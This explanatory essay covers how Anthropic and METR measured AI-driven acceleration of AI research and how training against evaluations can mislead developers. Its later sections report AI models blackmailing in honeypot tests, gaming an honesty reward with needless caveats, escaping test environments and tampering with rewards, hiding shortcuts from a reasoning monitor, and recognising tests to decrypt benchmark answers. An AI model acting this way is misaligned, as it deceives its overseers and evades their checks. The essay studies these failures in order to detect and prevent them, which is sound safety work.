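Benchmarks measure what a model can do, but not how fast a company's models are improving or why. Anthropic has to judge both because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when its models call for extra precautions, includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic's example of crossing that threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. In April 2026, the company began tracking its progress with an index that uses a single calculation to combine hundreds of tests, link old tests to new ones and fill gaps in the results. Between April and November, Anthropic's and METR's estimates of the change in pace ranged from 1.5 to 4.3 times, and much of that spread came from choices about how to do the calculation.

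### What the threshold covers

Anthropic worries about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development and the resulting models speed it up further. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model limited to selected partners because of its hacking ability, explains that the threshold should trigger early in such a loop, before progress becomes extremely fast.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, gives the policy's wording. Anthropic treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress for reasons that "likely relate to the automation of AI R&D". Staff judge the chance of replacement from their daily work with the models. Anthropic uses the index to test for acceleration.

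That wording contains no number. The Mythos Preview card offers doubling as an example, and also describes it as two years of progress in one. By July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 assessed whether there was a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". Doubling had gone from an example to the test itself, and now had to be sustained. Anthropic had revised the policy twice in the meantime, but had reworded only the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A company that moved twice as fast for four months might therefore meet the written acceleration threshold but not the July version.

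Only acceleration caused by AI counts, since extra staff or computing power can speed up progress without any feedback loop. Anthropic therefore uses the index mainly to rule out such acceleration. If overall progress has not sped up, it reasons, AI cannot have sped it up either. This assumes that nothing else is slowing progress down. If research became hard enough to halve the pace of progress, and AI doubled it, the index would still rise at its usual rate. Anthropic itself expects returns to research effort to diminish, so a steady trend is weaker evidence than it seems that AI has not sped up progress.

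Anthropic previously relied on a set of automated research tasks. Failing them showed that a model lacked skills it would need to speed up research substantially. Mythos Preview passed nearly all of the thresholds, so Anthropic could no longer use the tasks to rule out such a speedup.

### How the index turns scores into one number

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Anthropic adapted. The ECI relies on an item response model, a tool that exam boards use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the pupils are AI models and the questions are whole benchmarks:

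expected score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope a determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all known scores. Since only the difference C − D matters, the zero point is arbitrary, and Anthropic fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

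A small example shows how this works. Let every slope be 0.1.

- Model X scores 73% on an old test with a difficulty of 130. As σ(1) is 73%, X's capability must be 140.
- X scores 27% on a new test. As σ(−1) is 27%, the new test's difficulty must be 150.
- Model Y takes only the new test and scores 73%, so its capability must be 160.
- On the old test, which Y never took, the formula predicts a score of σ(3), or 95%.

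The calculation puts both tests on one scale and ranks two models that have only one test in common. It also gives a value of 95% for Y's missing result, which no table of scores would show.

The link between the tests depends entirely on X. If X had scored 32% on the new test, that test's estimated difficulty would be 147.5 and Y's estimated capability would be 157.5. An error of 5 percentage points in X's score therefore changes Y's estimate by 2.5 points. In a real index, many models link the tests, so a single error matters less, but the same problem occurs wherever few models have taken both tests.

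The formula also gives each model a single capability score, although real models are better at some things than others. Suppose a coding test and a mathematics test both have a difficulty of 150. A model scores 88% on coding, which alone would put its capability at 170, and 50% on mathematics, which alone would put it at 150. The least-squares fit to both is 158. With three such coding tests and one mathematics test, it is 163, and with one coding test and three mathematics tests, it is 154. Whoever chose the tests therefore decided, in effect, how much each skill counts, even though nobody picked explicit weights.

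Saturated tests also make the index less reliable. When nearly every available test is too easy for a new model, small errors in its scores become large errors in the index. With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 52% on a test implies 0.8 points more capability, while a rise from 95% to 97% implies 5.3 points.

### Anthropic's version and the slope ratio

Anthropic calls its version the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. The April calculation covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and tests connect the internal results with the public ones, so Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. Most of the tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score especially uncertain.

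To estimate a margin of error, Anthropic repeats the calculation 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much the score depends on individual benchmarks, but it cannot reveal a bias they all share, since every sample would have the same bias.

The slope ratio compares the index's recent growth with its earlier growth. Anthropic takes the best-scoring configuration of each of its models and drops any model that did not beat its predecessors. It chooses a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means the index is rising twice as fast as before. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three preceding models and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

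A single model can produce nearly that whole range. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put the earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year, based on eight models, and Mythos Preview at 5.8 points above it. At the old rate, 5.8 points take 5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years, so the model arrived about five months early. Suppose, to keep things simple, that every earlier model was exactly on the trend and that the later line runs straight from the breakpoint to Mythos Preview. If the breakpoint is t years before Mythos Preview, then:

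slope ratio = 1 + 5.8 ÷ (13.6 × t)

| Time from breakpoint to Mythos Preview | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 1.9 |

Each row has the same jump spread over a different length of time. In this simplified version, the ratio exceeds 2 when the breakpoint is less than about five months back. A company that reported only one breakpoint could have shown more or less than a doubling, depending on which one it chose. Anthropic reported the full range, which is the right approach when the data don't show which breakpoint to use.

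A bend that rests on one model could be a lasting increase in speed or a single jump followed by a return to the old speed, and the two look identical until more models arrive. Anthropic said in April that it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue. It also removed groups of benchmarks and models to test the ratio and found it relatively stable, though the size of the bend varied a good deal. It was most uncertain about which benchmarks to include.

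### From April to November

The later figures below for two autumn models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, come from their system cards, as reported by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate comes from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Result | Models and tests |
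|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview card | Slope ratio of 1.86 to 4.3 | Three breakpoints |
| Spring | Opus 4.7 card | 1.0 point above the old trend | Left out of the slope ratio |
| May | Opus 4.8 card | AECI of 155.5, slope ratios unchanged | 11 tests instead of 25; left out of the slope ratio |
| July | Opus 5 card | AECI of 162.1, slope ratios unchanged | 40 tests; left out of the slope ratio |
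| Autumn | Opus 5.5 card, then Haiku 5.5 card | Speed-up of at least 1.5, then about 1.7 | Without the newest internal models |
| November | METR | Speed-up of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Newest internal models added |

The "unchanged" ratio is a weaker finding than it sounds, because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored below Mythos Preview and so could not affect it under Anthropic's rule. The rule makes sense for tracking the company's best model, but it means neither release could confirm or refute the bend.

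Opus 5 scored 162.1, the highest score Anthropic had measured and 0.8 points above Claude Mythos 5, a model from June. The rule Anthropic described in April would seem to include Opus 5, but Anthropic left it out, noting that the two scores were statistically indistinguishable. Including it would most likely have reduced the ratio and made progress look slower, because a gain of 0.8 points in about six weeks is roughly 6.5 points a year, less than half the old trend.

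The published scores from spring and summer also fit the idea of a single jump. In May, Anthropic put Mythos Preview at 158.3. Opus 5, released three and a half months after Mythos Preview, scored 162.1. That gain of 3.8 points works out to about 13 points a year, close to the old rate. But the 158.3 comes from 11 tests and the 162.1 from 40. Anthropic also recalculates the entire index whenever it adds models, so old scores shift slightly. The shifts stay within the margins of error, but for Opus 5 those margins are 4 to 5 points, more than the gain itself.

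METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal scores that outsiders lacked. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave such models as the reason its figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card. The unreleased models also weaken the single-jump explanation. thezvi argues that the explanation is still defensible based on released models alone, but that the internal models rule it out.

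Leaving out unreleased models therefore lowered the estimate from 1.9 to 1.7. A developer can have good reasons to leave them out, since unfinished models may change and outsiders cannot check them. But the threshold concerns the speed of development inside the company, and unreleased models are the most relevant evidence of that. An index of released models shows progress late, and a delay of a few months matters more as progress speeds up.

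Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within the team. METR's interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate also varied beyond that interval across the methods METR examined, as Thomas points out in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*.

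The period chosen for comparison matters too. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the public ECI started growing 90% faster in April 2024, around the time step-by-step reasoning models were on the rise. Suppose progress ran at 1 unit a year before that date and 1.9 afterwards, and is now 2.9. The current rate is about 1.5 times the 1.9 rate, but twice the average of 1.45 for a baseline that covers equal stretches of both periods. METR named an unusually slow early period at Anthropic as one reason its estimate might be too high.

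An evaluator can limit such choices by using a statistical rule to choose the breakpoint, or to determine whether there is one. Epoch AI did this when it compared several curve shapes fitted to four public measures of AI progress. Three of the four had accelerated, but the data were not enough to establish a precise rate.

### Internal tests and public ones

The case for a jump at Mythos Preview also depends on whose tests go into the index. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cites a graph by the writer Ramez Naam that puts Mythos close to the trend on the ECI. Anthropic's version puts the same model five months ahead of trend. Epoch AI applied a modified ECI to about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. All of these results can be right because they measure different mixtures of skills.

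In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, while the public index contains more mathematics. As the example with the coding and mathematics tests showed, a different mix of tasks can easily move an uneven model's score by 5 points, which is nearly the whole gap between Mythos Preview and the old trend.

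Private tests have an advantage because their answers are less likely to leak into training data. Anthropic used the capability benchmarks its staff already track instead of assembling a special collection, and conceded that this is itself a form of selection. Companies tend to track the kinds of work they want their models to do, and they train their models for the same work. An index built from those benchmarks will tend to rise faster than one built from tests the company doesn't track, even if nobody tries to game it. Publishing the ratio with and without the internal tests would show how much this matters.

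METR noted that Anthropic's index may overstate progress on vaguer work because it concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check. But METR also saw signs that the index sometimes grew more slowly than the models' real-world impact.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Anthropic's index had already shown a bend in April, and even the lowest of its ratios was close to 2. The company nevertheless concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, while holding that conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. Besides staff experience, Anthropic gave four reasons:

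- Interviews with the researchers involved traced the identifiable gains to human work, done without much help from the weaker models of the time.
- The index describes the development of Mythos Preview, while the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview can do for the development of later models.
- Technical staff reported that the model made them about 4 times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this raised the overall pace by less than a factor of 2.
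- Several early reports of major research contributions by the model turned out, on closer inspection, to describe something smaller or different.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic says they are also the hardest to substantiate in public. METR's later findings give them some support. METR considers it likely that causes other than AI played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025.

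The argument about timing is sound, but it limits the index's use as an early warning. A model's effect on research becomes visible only in its successors, which may take many months to finish. If a developer waits for that effect to appear in the slope ratio, it will be applying the threshold to a model it has already used for all that time, so earlier warning requires forecasting the effect.

The productivity argument depends on how productivity gains convert into overall progress, which Anthropic did not spell out. It estimated that doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times the fourfold gain it had observed, or about a 40-fold gain. If progress grows as a power of productivity, the exponent is ln 2 ÷ ln 40, or about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3. If the exponent is instead 0.55, the weight for labour that Kwa cites in his note on researcher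 uplift for METR, the same gain speeds up progress by a factor of 2.1.

That comparison assumes that the 4 means the same thing in both calculations, which is doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what Anthropic meant by it. On one reading, the company benefits as much as it would if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour. On a weaker reading, staff finish certain tasks four times as fast but spend much of their day on other things. By October, employees using the best internal model estimated their average gain at about 12 times, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5. With an exponent of 0.19, that gives a speed-up of only 1.6 times. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence.

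METR put the share of the current acceleration that comes from AI at about 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty, as Infobae reports. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. With an overall speed-up of 1.9, and if the 80% applies to the added pace, AI alone raises the pace by a factor of:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

For AI alone to double the pace, the overall speed-up would have to be 1 + 1 ÷ 0.8 = 2.25, which is above METR's central estimate but inside its interval. Read strictly, the July wording could mean that Anthropic had not quite reached a doubling caused by AI, though 1.72 could still be dramatic enough under the policy itself. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside the policy, and thezvi quotes her view that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already.

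### METR's reviews and Anthropic's answer

In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it can do the whole job. METR noted that much of the evidence, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, was not public.

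The April card again included a small survey, in which one of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would lower these numbers, as they had for the previous model, but it did not hold any.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to METR's November assessment the day it came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the company's decision to redact much of the report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and he accepted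 that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also promised an analysis of where Anthropic stood relative to its policy.

### The index has no natural unit

All of these ratios assume that a point at 160 represents as much capability as a point at 130, but only the formula sets the size of a point. With a slope of 0.1, a model at a test's difficulty level scores 50%, a model 10 points higher scores 73%, and a model 20 points higher scores 88%. The formula treats both 10-point steps as equal gains in capability, which is a modelling convention rather than a finding about the models.

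The choice of convention can create or remove an acceleration. Suppose an index stands at 130, then 140 a year later and 160 the year after that. Growth has gone from 10 points a year to 20, a slope ratio of 2. Now define a new scale:

U = ln(C − 120)

The readings become ln 10, ln 20 and ln 40. Each is 0.69 above the one before, so the slope ratio is 1, and the doubling appears on only one of the two scales. If we replace C with 120 + e^U in the formula for expected scores, it gives each of these models exactly the same score as before on every test, so we can't use benchmark results to determine which scale is right.

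Anthropic adopted Epoch's formula for the index rather than inventing a scale to suit its results. Its progress on that scale had been steady for some time, so we can read 5.8 points as five months of past progress, which is easier to understand. This conversion works well for the range of capability that earlier models covered. Mythos Preview is above that range, where few tests are hard enough to calibrate the scale, so the conversion is less reliable for the models that raise the question of whether progress has accelerated.

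The index can also be converted into a measure with a meaning of its own. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the statistical consultant abstatisticalconsulting read the AECI values off Anthropic's published chart and converted them into METR time horizons, which are measured in hours. Hours are real units, but somebody still has to decide whether going from 1 hour to 2 is as big a step as going from 100 to 200, or from 100 to 101. Epoch found that both measures accelerated in 2024, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both consist of tasks that are easy to score, and developers train their models on tasks of that kind.

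If straight-line trends on the AECI have predicted each new generation's scores better than those on other scales, that is a reason to use it, and a model that beats the forecast is a real surprise. In April, Anthropic ran a related check by recalculating the index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break from the trend. A good forecasting record would support the claim that models are arriving earlier than the old trend predicted, but it would give less support to the claim that progress is exactly twice as fast.

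### Judgement and incentive

The slope ratio never decided whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In each card from April to July, the company gave the most weight to its staff's experience that the model was not close to replacing them. In April this was a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic admitted that outsiders would find its basis hard to inspect.

The choices around the index did not all favour the same result:

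| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Using mostly internal tests | Put Mythos Preview further above the trend |
| Leaving out models that were not the company's best | Kept the slope ratio higher |
| Leaving out the newest internal models | Lowered the estimate from 1.9 to 1.7 |
| Crediting the gains before April to people | Kept the company below the threshold |
| Requiring the doubling to be sustained | Made the threshold harder to cross |

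The choices about which tests and models to count partly offset one another, but the choices about how to interpret the result made the company less likely to cross the threshold. This suggests that a reviewer should spend at least as much time checking the interpretation as the arithmetic. It does not show what anyone's motives were, and METR's findings partly support the decision to credit people with the early gains.

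Anthropic's incentives were mixed as well. Crossing a safety threshold brings scrutiny, and the company's chief executive was publicly calling for slower progress while METR was working. But fast progress appeals to investors, and Scripps News reported that Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest share offering ever. The written threshold leaves room for either incentive to matter because it does not specify how large an acceleration counts as dramatic, which earlier period to compare it with, whether to count unreleased models, or how much of the acceleration must come from AI.

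## When training improves the score and not the behaviour

Anthropic calculates its capability index once a model exists. Developers see many other scores while building a model and use them to decide what to change. Measuring dishonesty has little point if nobody acts on the result, but acting on it lets the test influence the model it measures. The dishonesty rate can then fall because the model has become more honest or because it has learned something that helps only on the test, and you can't tell which from the rate alone.

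### Four routes from a score to a model

A score can shape a model in four ways:

- The developer trains the model on data that resembles the test.
- The developer saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and keeps the one that scores best.
- The developer uses the metric, or a close relative of it, as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earned a high reward more likely.
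- Staff study the failures that the test reveals and repair only those.

All four are ordinary engineering practices, and a developer can use any of them without thinking of the score as a target. They differ in how strongly they optimize the score. Keeping the best of ten checkpoints mostly exploits existing differences, some of them due to luck, while using the score as a reward trains the model in every round toward whatever raises it.

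Fixing only the failures that a test reveals is the easiest of these problems to overlook, because the test result is the same whether or not the fix carries over to untested situations. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of all situations, and a test covers a tenth of those situations, with the same 20% failure rate. If the developer removes every failure in the tested situations, the test result falls to 0%. The overall rate also falls to 0% if the fix carries over completely, but only to 18% if it doesn't carry over at all.

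### How hard a developer can push

Many developers train a language model using a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because these predictions are imperfect, optimising too hard against the reward model eventually makes the language model's answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurements of when this happens.

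Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and defined its score as the true reward. They used its labels to train other reward models, most of them much smaller, to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the true reward.

They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the language model had moved from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of:

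ln(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the starting model)

It is zero if the two models behave identically. The curves use its square root, d. The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The KL divergence is then ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.2 for 10 answers and 2.4 for 1,000. For this method, the results fitted a simple formula:

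true reward = d(α − βd)

Here α is the rate at which the true reward rises at first, and β determines how soon the proxy's errors overtake the gains. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward peaks at d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10. If the proxy's own score rises in step with d, which is roughly what happened at high values, the two columns separate like this:

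| d | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

A developer that had promised a proxy score of 8 would have to optimize well past the peak to reach it, and would end up with a model no better than the one it had at a score of 2. However, the invented constants exaggerate how much room there is to optimize. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n with up to 60,000 answers, which is a d of only about 3.2, and reaching 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question. They still saw the true reward rise and then fall, so some of the real peaks came much sooner.

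For reinforcement learning the curve had a different form:

true reward = d(α − β ln d)

This method moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so a given distance d represents different amounts of optimisation in the two cases.

Gao and colleagues point out that the regressional kind of Goodhart's law, in which luck inflates a high score, would never by itself make the true reward decline. Something else must also have contributed to the fall after the peak, such as the model finding kinds of answer that the proxy had not been trained to score.

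Larger proxies and more training data both helped. A common safeguard, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, did not improve the true reward the model achieved at any given distance from that point. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Later work confirmed the shape of the curves more firmly than the formulas. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found over-optimisation even in newer methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model as a proxy. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted their results well, but so did a quadratic in d.

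Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

√(min(ln M, K))

Further optimisation therefore helps only until K reaches ln M. After that the developer needs more data, which helps slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. In experiments over that range, a √(ln M) curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak reward. But Aouad and colleagues again used a large reward model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model on the reward.

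A company that trains against its own honesty score can fill in only the proxy column of the table. To fill in the other column, it would need a better measure of honesty, used on at least a sample of answers and kept out of training.

### Practising for the blackmail test

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to fix this in Claude Sonnet 4, and directly compares training on scenarios like those in the test with training on other material. Its main score is the average rate of misbehaviour in three honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to do wrong. One tempts the model to commit blackmail, another to sabotage a rival's research, and the third to frame somebody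 for a crime.

The researchers first used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test, each giving an AI system a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had resisted the temptation. Although every example showed the right action, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

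Next they generated responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to think carefully and oppose deception, then removed those instructions before training. The responses now tended to explain why the action would be wrong, and training on them worked much better.

The researchers also built a set of conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and asks the model for advice. The model takes no action and has nothing of its own at stake, so these conversations look quite unlike the test.

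| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, scaled up | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) The last two rows have the same score, so a developer using the honeypots as a target could not tell them apart. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas similar to the honeypots brought no improvement on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best overall. They conclude that training on scenarios like those in the test is risky, because it hides misalignment from the developer without removing much of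 it.

Anthropic's released models show the same pattern. Of these, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on the synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and the later 4.6 models.

The good data seems to have had high-quality reasoning in common. In the last step of preparing the advice set, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, the model trained on the advice set misbehaved in 19% of the honeypots, nearly as often as with no extra training. So a developer cannot assume that training will generalise just because the training data differs from the test.

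Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets on the same three honeypot scenarios, which amounts to choosing the advice set by its score. A drop from 22% to 1% is too large to attribute to lucky selection, but the broader assessment is better evidence that the improvement was general. That assessment also covers a finite list of failures, and most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

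After Anthropic reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, a post on its Alignment Science Blog described agents in other simulated workplaces altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting on their behalf. The earlier progress may still be real, since a model can stop blackmailing people and still falsify records, but these cases show that it may not extend to other kinds of misconduct.

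### A reward for honesty, and what the model did with it

Using a metric as a reward puts the most pressure on a model to game it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training Claude Mythos Preview in February with a reward meant to encourage honesty. The model kept gaming the reward by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. It also wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic threw away three days of training, went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the training tasks.

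A scoring rule can reward a model for adding caveats to everything. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, 20 of them false, and loses one point for each false claim without a caveat. If it adds caveats only to the 25 claims it is least sure of, and 15 of those are false, it loses 5 points. If it adds a caveat to every claim, it loses no points, but the caveats don't help readers tell which claims to doubt.

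A small change to the rule reverses the result. If the model also loses half a point for each caveat on a true claim, the totals are:

| Use of caveats | Points lost under the first rule | Points lost under the second rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| On the 25 least certain claims | 5 | 10 |
| On all claims | 0 | 40 |

An evaluator can check a finished model for the same thing by comparing the error rates of claims with and without caveats. In the careful model's output, 60% of the claims with a caveat are false, compared with 7% of the others. If the two rates are about equal, the caveats carry no information.

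Anthropic noticed the problem from the model's writing. Those three days would presumably have looked like progress if it had checked only the reward. Rewards may be similarly misleading in many other training tasks. When the company froze changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of them for faults including exploitable rewards, broken tasks and wrong settings. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

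Training a model on rewards it can game can worsen its behaviour as well as make its score misleading. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several released models did not go nearly as far. The experiment used only exploitable tasks, so it represents a worst case rather than a normal training run.

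Hubinger and co-workers at Anthropic and Redwood Research (2025) found that a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks went on to reason about malicious goals and attempt sabotage. They then gave the model standard safety training, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. It behaved well in chat-like tests but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. A developer that tested only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked.

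### Google's misapplied penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out whether a model is cheating. Developers can measure the share of reasoning in which a model discusses a shortcut, and they may be tempted to lower it by penalizing the reasoning itself. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google described a training run that did this by accident, because a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

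Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run that did not feed into any product (Cheng, 2026, quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of the solutions that go with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

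If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, would become 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, or by about 10%. That is much smaller than the 61% drop in suspicious words, which is possible because the model could mention a shortcut more briefly or in milder terms. A developer that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while cheating became more common and silent cheating roughly quadrupled.

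In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which helps identify the cause. This is only one small run, and it can't show how large the effect would be in a production model. According to a passage reproduced in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's policy is to avoid training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Google thus gives up an easy way to reduce visible misbehaviour in exchange for keeping the reasoning useful as evidence.

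### Recognising the test

A model can also use evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, to do well on a test that played no part in its training.

Knowing that it is being tested can help a model find the answers on a capability test. BrowseComp tests how well models can find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. This is impressive, but the benchmark would count it as skill at searching.

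A model that passes a safety test might behave differently if it thought the situation was real. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

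It is easy to read too much into the 96%. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and believing it need not change what the model does. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, and b the share of real tasks in which it does. If it misbehaves at rate s when it suspects a test and at rate u when it does not, then:

real rate − test rate = (a − b) × (u − s)

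Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of tests (a) and 20% of real tasks (b), and misbehaves 2% of the time when it suspects a test (s) and 10% of the time when it doesn't (u). It then misbehaves in 2.3% of tests and 8.4% of real tasks, so the test misses most of the problem. There would be no gap if the model suspected a test equally often in both settings (a = b), or if suspicion didn't change how often it misbehaved (s = u). The gap depends on all four numbers, so it can't be calculated from the 96% alone.

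A high rate of suspicion makes the other rates harder to measure. If the model showed suspicion in about 96% of 1,000 test runs, only about 40 would show none. If it misbehaved in 10% of those 40, the standard error would be 4.7 percentage points. The model might also be suspicious in some of those runs without saying so. Anthropic warned in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

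OpenAI has measured all the parts of this comparison and found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a test of whether an agent respects warnings and at similar moments in real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real tasks. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

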